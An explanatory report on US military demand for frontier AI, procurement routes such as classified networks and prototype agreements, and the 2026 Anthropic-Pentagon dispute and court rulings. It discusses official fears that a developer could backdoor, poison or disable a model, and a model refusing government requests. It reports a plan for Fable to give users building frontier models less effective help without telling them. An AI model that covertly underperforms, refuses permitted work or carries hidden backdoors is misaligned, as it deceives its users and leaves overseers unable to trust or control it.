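# Military and State Demand for Frontier AI and Its Effect on AI Companies and AI Policy

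## How governments obtain frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the US armed forces and intelligence agencies have been buying access since 2024. The US government also regulates these companies. This raises the question of whether the developer, the officials who use a model or the legislature should decide what the model may do when the government uses it. Because the government has state powers as well as being a customer, it may also change what developers permit and what they lobby for, and may exempt itself from rules it makes for others. Most of the public record concerns the United States, though other governments also buy access.

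Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and then produce text, software code or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the results as "convincing but not always correct". Unlike a missile guidance system, which does one job, the same model can fill in a travel form and summarise intercepted messages without modification, so a seller cannot tell from the product what the buyer will do with it.

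A government could in principle train its own frontier models, but the talent and money are in industry. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, cites a Stanford estimate that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024. Models also become outdated quickly. In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the newest models reach military users within 30 days of public release.

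### What armed forces want from them

Hegseth's strategy is also the plainest official list of intended uses. For warfighting, he ordered work on AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. He also asked for faster combat simulation. An intelligence project is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". For office work, he wanted three million civilian and military staff to have access to the leading models.

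Intelligence agencies have a more specific reason to buy because they collect far more than their analysts can read. When Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies, the uses they named were mostly processing large amounts of data, finding patterns in it and reviewing documents. Agencies also want models for cyber operations. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, even as the administration tried to ban the company from government work.

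Office work is the best-documented use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. Staff use the portal for planning papers, logistics and administration. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and cut many tasks "from months to days".

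The release offers no measurements to support that last claim. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon was citing the amount of use as proof of success. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official as saying that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil was not connected to the official's inbox and offered no way to build agents. The remark about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal by May, unless that count includes something as simple as a saved set of instructions. Demand for these models is easier to document than how much they help.

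### From the developer to a classified network

Secret military networks have no link to the public internet, so a soldier using one cannot open the ChatGPT website. The model has to run on approved computers inside the network. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5, where GenAI.mil's models run, covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. A company needs accreditation from a Pentagon agency before it can host anything at Level 6, and few had it in 2024.

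Developers did not have it, so they borrowed it. Claude's path in 2024 went as follows:

1. Anthropic trained the model.
2. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, supplied the computing and an accredited service for running models on it.
3. Palantir, a contractor that makes data-analysis software for armies and spy agencies, hosted the model in its own Level 6 environment and connected it to its AI platform.
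4. An analyst then typed questions into Palantir's software.

Scientific American reported that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. It reached them through a chain of companies in which the contractor is the agency's immediate supplier. The developer is two steps removed from the person using its model, so it can set conditions on that person's use only through other companies' agreements.

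Other developers' models reach governments in different ways. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, which received approval for the highest classification level in 2025. Google could supply its own model through its own cloud; Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* dates Google's Level 6 accreditation to June of that year. Governments also obtain models as part of larger military programs, such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting.

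On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon then announced direct agreements with eight companies to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It called all eight "frontier" companies, which is a loose use of the term. Oracle and Amazon were included chiefly for their cloud services, and Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight had contracts in May and others were still settling the details. The announcement did not include start dates or prices.

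The Pentagon said it signed so many developers at once because it feared depending on one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees its technology, told reporters in September that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake, since the leading model changes every month. By then his department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to rivals, and had finished the switch in Palantir's systems months earlier. The military can evidently replace a model deep inside its software within months, which limits how much leverage any one developer gets from being there first.

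### Prototype agreements and the sums attached to them

Federal agencies usually buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard terms on competition, pricing and audits. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, also maintains a catalogue of pre-approved vendors from which agencies can order. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is legally distinct from a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement and is not subject to the acquisition rulebook. It used this form for its July 2025 awards to four frontier developers. Anthropic described its own as "a two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling".

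Congress first granted the power to use other transaction agreements in 1989, to the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and has widened it several times since. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the agreements appeal to both sides because they can negotiate the terms from scratch. A software company that has never sold to the military can avoid building a special accounting system for the government, and can bargain over intellectual property and permitted uses. This flexibility comes with less oversight, and GAO has warned repeatedly that the agreements reduce accountability and transparency.

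AI developers can easily meet the conditions for a prototype project. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a "prototype" can be a pilot or a new application of commercial technology for defence purposes, so adapting an existing chatbot qualifies. One way to satisfy the statute is to give a significant role to a company that does little traditional defence business. If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may then buy at full scale from the same companies without a new competition. According to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the Pentagon's university for purchasing staff, officials may declare one part of a project complete and move it into production while the rest continues.

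More expensive prototypes need more senior approval. If officials expect a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must make a written finding. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees of Congress 30 days in advance. This notice rule does not apply to an agreement with a $200 million ceiling.

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed, typically by placing an order, and an outlay is money it has paid. Press coverage of these deals tends to lead with the ceiling because it is the largest of these figures and often the only public one.

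A contract's ceiling can be far higher than what the government spends. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement, valued at up to $21.9 billion, for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled the program back after the headsets had technical problems. GAO's figures show that in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft through other transaction agreements of every kind, about 8 per cent of the headset ceiling. Those figures cover only four years, and a new product starts slowly, but the ceiling was still a poor estimate of Microsoft's income from the headset. The ceilings on the AI awards call for the same caution. Washington Technology reported that the four developers would have to compete for individual task orders, in which case an award is closer to a licence to bid than to a sale.

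### Three places where a limit can sit

A developer that does not want its model used to monitor its own country's citizens can put that limit in its usage policy, in the contract or in the model.

A usage policy is the set of rules a developer publishes for its customers. The developer can write and change these rules without customers' agreement. The policy binds a government only to the extent that the purchase agreement makes compliance a condition, and the developer may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network.

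Contract terms bind both sides, and neither can change them alone. If one side breaks them, the other can sue or end the contract. When asked what it would do if the government broke its terms, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract. Outsiders usually cannot check such terms. Warren asked for the full language of all eight classified-network agreements and wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing of substance about them except that they allow "lawful operational use".

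Developers also train models to decline certain requests, so the model can refuse as soon as a user asks, with no lawyer involved. This training can also block legitimate work. A model that tends to refuse requests involving classified documents is of little use to somebody whose job is reading them, and Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises versions that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Developers can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These help only while the developer can run and update them, which is simple in a cloud and much harder on a drone or a laptop in the field.

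A red line is a use that a developer says it will not permit for any customer, and the developer can enforce it in one or several ways. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions as its red lines, and describes enforcing them through contract clauses, classifiers, cloud-only delivery and security-cleared staff. OpenAI also claimed there that rivals had relied mainly on usage policies. It was defending a deal it had struck the day before, so its account of competitors' safeguards deserves less weight.

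The Pentagon wants its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" of the models. In the January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave his officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that standard, a developer cannot impose limits stricter than the law, through either its usage policy or the contract. Google's classified agreement goes further and states that the company has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

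It remains unsettled whether a model supplied to the Pentagon may refuse lawful requests. Hegseth's order does not mention refusals, which can block a lawful use just as a contract clause can. The Pentagon has left a developer's controls in place at least once. Its agreement with OpenAI allows it to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes," but by OpenAI's account the company keeps full discretion over its technical safeguards.

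The limits under this standard depend on what the law forbids, which in some areas is little. Warren pointed out that no statute bars the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can amend, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### A customer that also governs

The German sociologist Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* gave the standard definition of a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Weber meant that everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows, and that the state can generally enforce this limit. A company that sells a model to an army is selling to the body that holds this monopoly and that will also enforce, or decline to enforce, the contract between them.

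The United States government has means of persuasion that no commercial customer can match. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can negotiate or buy elsewhere. The government can do both, and it can also change the law. Public agencies issue the permits for the data centres and power plants on which developers depend. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can sue to stop a merger. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon can also label a supplier a national security risk, as it did to Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused its terms.

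The official negotiating with a developer holds only some of these powers. Congress passes the statutes, judges can strike down an agency's action, and the Pentagon's purchasing staff have no say over mergers. But a president appoints the heads of most of the departments involved, and a developer deciding whether to refuse a military request has to consider all of them.

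## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions and whose opinions are the best record of the dispute. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

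### Two years of use with restrictions

Claude had run on classified networks through Palantir since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic allowed these users more than its ordinary customers, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model would pick a target and launch a strike on its own. Lin found, from evidence the government did not dispute, that Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

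For most of that time the Pentagon showed no sign that it considered the two prohibitions dangerous. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, and the agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. Lin found no record of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic from before the last days of February 2026.

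### The talks over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, which became its red lines. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy made the Pentagon's position policy for every AI contract.

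Amodei gave Michael different reasons for each red line. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. He also worried that Claude would gather more information about Americans than its user had intended. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. A more reliable model could in principle resolve the weapons objection, but it would do much less to resolve the surveillance objection, which was mainly about the law.

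In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's operations. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Meanwhile the argument became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI inside democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Reporters described both sides' positions, citing unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both mentioned the publicity unhappily in their emails.

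### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

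The two threats are hard to justify together, since the Act is for suppliers the government needs and a supply-chain designation is for suppliers it distrusts. It is also unclear whether the Act would have worked, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and Hegseth wanted different terms. No court had to decide whether the Act can be used to change a supplier's terms. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act by the end of the week.

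Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought AI could undermine democratic values "in a narrow set of cases", and that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely and reliably do. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. According to Fox News, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it had any interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On that account, the Pentagon was refusing to rule out two uses it did not want, and the disagreement was over who had the right to rule them out.

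At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

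Among civilian agencies, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within the week. Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

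The six-month phase-out kept Claude in military systems during a war. Press reports said US forces used it in operations against Iran after the ban. Fox News reported that the military publicly confirmed only that it was using "advanced AI tools" in that conflict and that humans made the final decisions. Using Claude would not have broken the ban, since Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. But it seems inconsistent with the claim that Claude was too dangerous for contractors to use. Anthropic made much the same point in its request for an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

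### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. Congress wrote the older law in 2010 because it feared that a globalised electronics industry would let enemies tamper with military systems. The newer law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws overlap considerably, but the differences in their wording matter to the court cases.

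| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| The danger | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| What it can forbid | Supplying national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
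| Written finding | The exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials and an explanation to committees of Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an urgent case |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

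Under either law, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its own sensitive systems and from contractors' work on them. Neither law lets it tell an aircraft manufacturer to stop using Claude in its civilian business, which Hegseth did in his post. Government lawyers later conceded that this part of the post had no basis in statute. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it, but would not agree to an injunction against it. Trump's order also went beyond § 3252, which gives the Pentagon no authority over what other agencies buy.

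Anthropic's customers could not tell which parts of the posts were enforceable. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company with worries, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, and nobody has been able to check them because an injunction blocked most of the measures within a month.

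### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the official justification in a four-page memo on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He described an AI model as a black box that is easy to manipulate. A hostile developer could hide biases or backdoors in it, or disable it in the middle of an operation if it thought that the military had crossed a red line. Much of this would apply to any developer, so Michael had to explain why Anthropic was worse. He pointed to how it had behaved over the course of the negotiations:

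- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the military more than the law does.
- It asked for an approval role in operations. Michael later told the court what he meant by this: at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.
- It used private talks for its own publicity and grew "increasingly hostile" in the press.
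- During active military operations, it questioned a use of Claude that Michael thought its existing terms clearly permitted. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a software vendor.

Government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They argued that cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have been enough, because the company could still supply the military as a subcontractor. This argument has some merit, since Claude had first reached classified networks through Palantir. But Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors.

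At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put less weight on sabotage. She suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This claim is more modest than the one in Michael's memo and does not depend on Anthropic being able to tamper with anything. A supplier that has refused two uses might refuse a third after officers have come to rely on its model.

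Anthropic had good answers to much of the memo. A model on a military network does not change by itself, and the company cannot alter it or switch it off from outside. Anthropic has to train a new model to update Claude, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that model before installing it. The Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

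The government presented no evidence against Anthropic's technical account, and its argument changed over time. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger from updates. By the summer the government was relying on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

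### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It had to challenge the designation made under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, and it challenged the § 3252 designation and the two social media posts in federal court in San Francisco. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), Lin blocked the § 3252 designation and both posts with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and called it an "Orwellian notion" that the law let the government brand Anthropic a potential adversary. She issued her final ruling on 27 August.

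The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held primarily that the government punished Anthropic for its speech. A company making that claim must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

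Lin relied mostly on officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press as a factor that raised its risk level. The government replied that it would have judged the risk to be the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without trouble, the private emails had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told her that Anthropic might covertly alter a model whatever its contract said, which she took as an admission that signing would not have spared Anthropic the ban.

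She found that the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael had thought a deal was close. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model, while other agencies prepared to use it.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no warning and no chance to correct the Pentagon's mistakes about how Claude works. She held that Congress wrote § 3252 to deal with covert acts by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress what milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment, which Pentagon rules say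 should come from the under secretary for intelligence, came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The judge wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was still free to choose a vendor other than Anthropic, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also had no authority over the designation under the 2018 Act.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

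On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

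The court divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 Act covers. His argument in the D.C. Circuit opinion starts from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The later dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model would shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

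On this reasoning, a supplier that plans no sabotage can still be a supply-chain risk if it has built in limits and the military cannot be sure when they will apply. The wording of the 2018 Act fits this reading better than that of § 3252, because it refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary". That may explain part of the split between the courts. But the red lines were contract terms, and Lin had found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The one refusal by Claude that she described in detail involved a version the military did not use.

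The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. In urgent cases, the Act lets an agency take action first and hear from the supplier afterwards. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

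Differences between the statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the majority's argument. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the talks had continued after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas thought the insults in Hegseth's post had little bearing on whether the action was lawful, and that the post was essentially about the contract.

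Lin and Katsas both argued from the timing. Lin ruled out the restrictions as the cause because the Pentagon had tolerated them for two years, while Katsas ruled out the advocacy because the Pentagon had tolerated that too. In February, Anthropic turned down a firm demand and did so publicly, so the timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the publicity prompted the government's response. Lin had other evidence, mainly the breadth of a ban that covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business. Katsas was reviewing a narrower measure, which a purely contractual motive explains more easily.

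Henderson dissented because she concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also attributes her dissent to the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, but it reports in its summary that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition. This must be an error, since that argument would have been a reason to vote with the majority.

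While both rulings stand, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon or work on Pentagon contracts through another company. The wider bans in the two social media posts have no force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not given the notice that Congress required.

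Others have criticised the majority's reading of the Act. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less idea of what might get them excluded. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have also urged the court to rehear the case.

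The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three is a small number to base a forecast on.

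## The case that the state should decide how its military uses AI

Neither court had to rule on whether a developer should set limits on an army. Many people who thought the ban excessive also thought Anthropic should not have asked for a say. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson described "near universal dismay" at the designation, even among people who agreed that a company should not have a veto over the military. There are several separate arguments for leaving these decisions to the state, and some depend much more than others on how AI develops.

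### Who decides what "defensive" means

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argues that elected leaders should make the judgements that limits on military AI like Anthropic's require. Under a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defensive ones, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. In a post that Stratechery reproduces, Luckey asked about defending an asset during an offensive, or parking a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers its presence offensive. Even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier's executives, whom voters cannot remove, get a say in these judgements.

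Luckey also has a practical objection. If every company set its own restrictions, he said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), military planners would have to check each operation against "five different companies' versions" of the limits. This objection has become stronger since the Pentagon began putting several developers' models on its classified networks.

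Luckey made a much broader claim in an interview described in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). He said that a defence company should not add its own restrictions to the law's when choosing whom to work with, because that would lead to a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy. His example was Google, which in 2018 pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing drone footage with AI. But a company that declines to sell only withholds its own work, and Maven continued without Google. A company that interprets the word "defensive" during a war does have some control over how the war is fought.

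Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that Luckey's worry could be a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract and find an easier supplier. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders command the army and that private citizens must work for the army on whatever terms those leaders set. Wiblin associates the second idea with China and North Korea. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. A poll doesn't give a company any authority, but this one makes it harder to say that Anthropic was defying the public.

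Luckey's argument is strongest where a legislature has decided something. Congress has passed no statute on lethal autonomous weapons, so for now the "elected leaders" he refers to are the president and the president's appointees. Luckey also told Axios that somebody more tactful could probably have got terms equivalent to Anthropic's. This is hard to reconcile with his view that those terms are incompatible with democracy, since negotiating them tactfully would not make them more democratic.

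### Losing a model in the middle of an operation

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more immediate worry that the military could lose access to AI during an operation. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), this worry grew after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called this a routine question, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that they might lose access. Michael said he asked himself "what if this software went down", or refused a request, during the next such raid. He went to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier, since Claude was then the only frontier model authorised for classified work.

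Michael had already argued with Anthropic about emergencies. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported a December conversation about a scenario with hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael told Pirate Wires that the military would have 90 seconds to act and no human could do the job. He said Anthropic's side allowed that this might be an exception, but wanted a call each time. Anthropic has called his account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. Although missile defence is a strange use for a language model, a limit that someone has to lift by telephone would also fail in many slower emergencies.

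Some of the Pentagon's critics concede this point. Dwarkesh Patel attacked the designation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, but wrote that as defense secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too. He imagined Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, while reserving the right to cancel if Musk judged that Congress had not authorised a war. An army could not safely rely on a network that its owner might withdraw on those grounds, even though the condition sounds reasonable.

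The comparison doesn't fit Claude well. SpaceX runs Starlink, but Anthropic says it has no "kill switch" for the copies of Claude on military networks, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Claude Gov does contain a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot interrupt the model. The government conceded in that court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Wiblin, the contract also did not let Anthropic withdraw Claude suddenly.

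Michael's worry about refusals is harder to dismiss. Any model trained to refuse some requests may refuse one it should carry out, and the Pentagon's tests cannot cover every situation in a war. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on this danger when it upheld the designation. The danger is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly and keep a second model ready.

A developer might also weaken a future version on purpose. In June, Anthropic released Fable, a publicly available version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. According to the launch documents, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Fable would give less effective help to anyone using it to develop frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It soon dropped the secrecy and said that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older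 model.

Thompson wrote that the original plan validated "some of its critics' worst fears" about Anthropic as a supplier. He has a point, because Anthropic had shown that it was able and willing to degrade a model without alerting the user. But it had announced the policy publicly, and the policy applied to a commercial service. Hegseth made his finding three months earlier, so the plan cannot have been one of his reasons.

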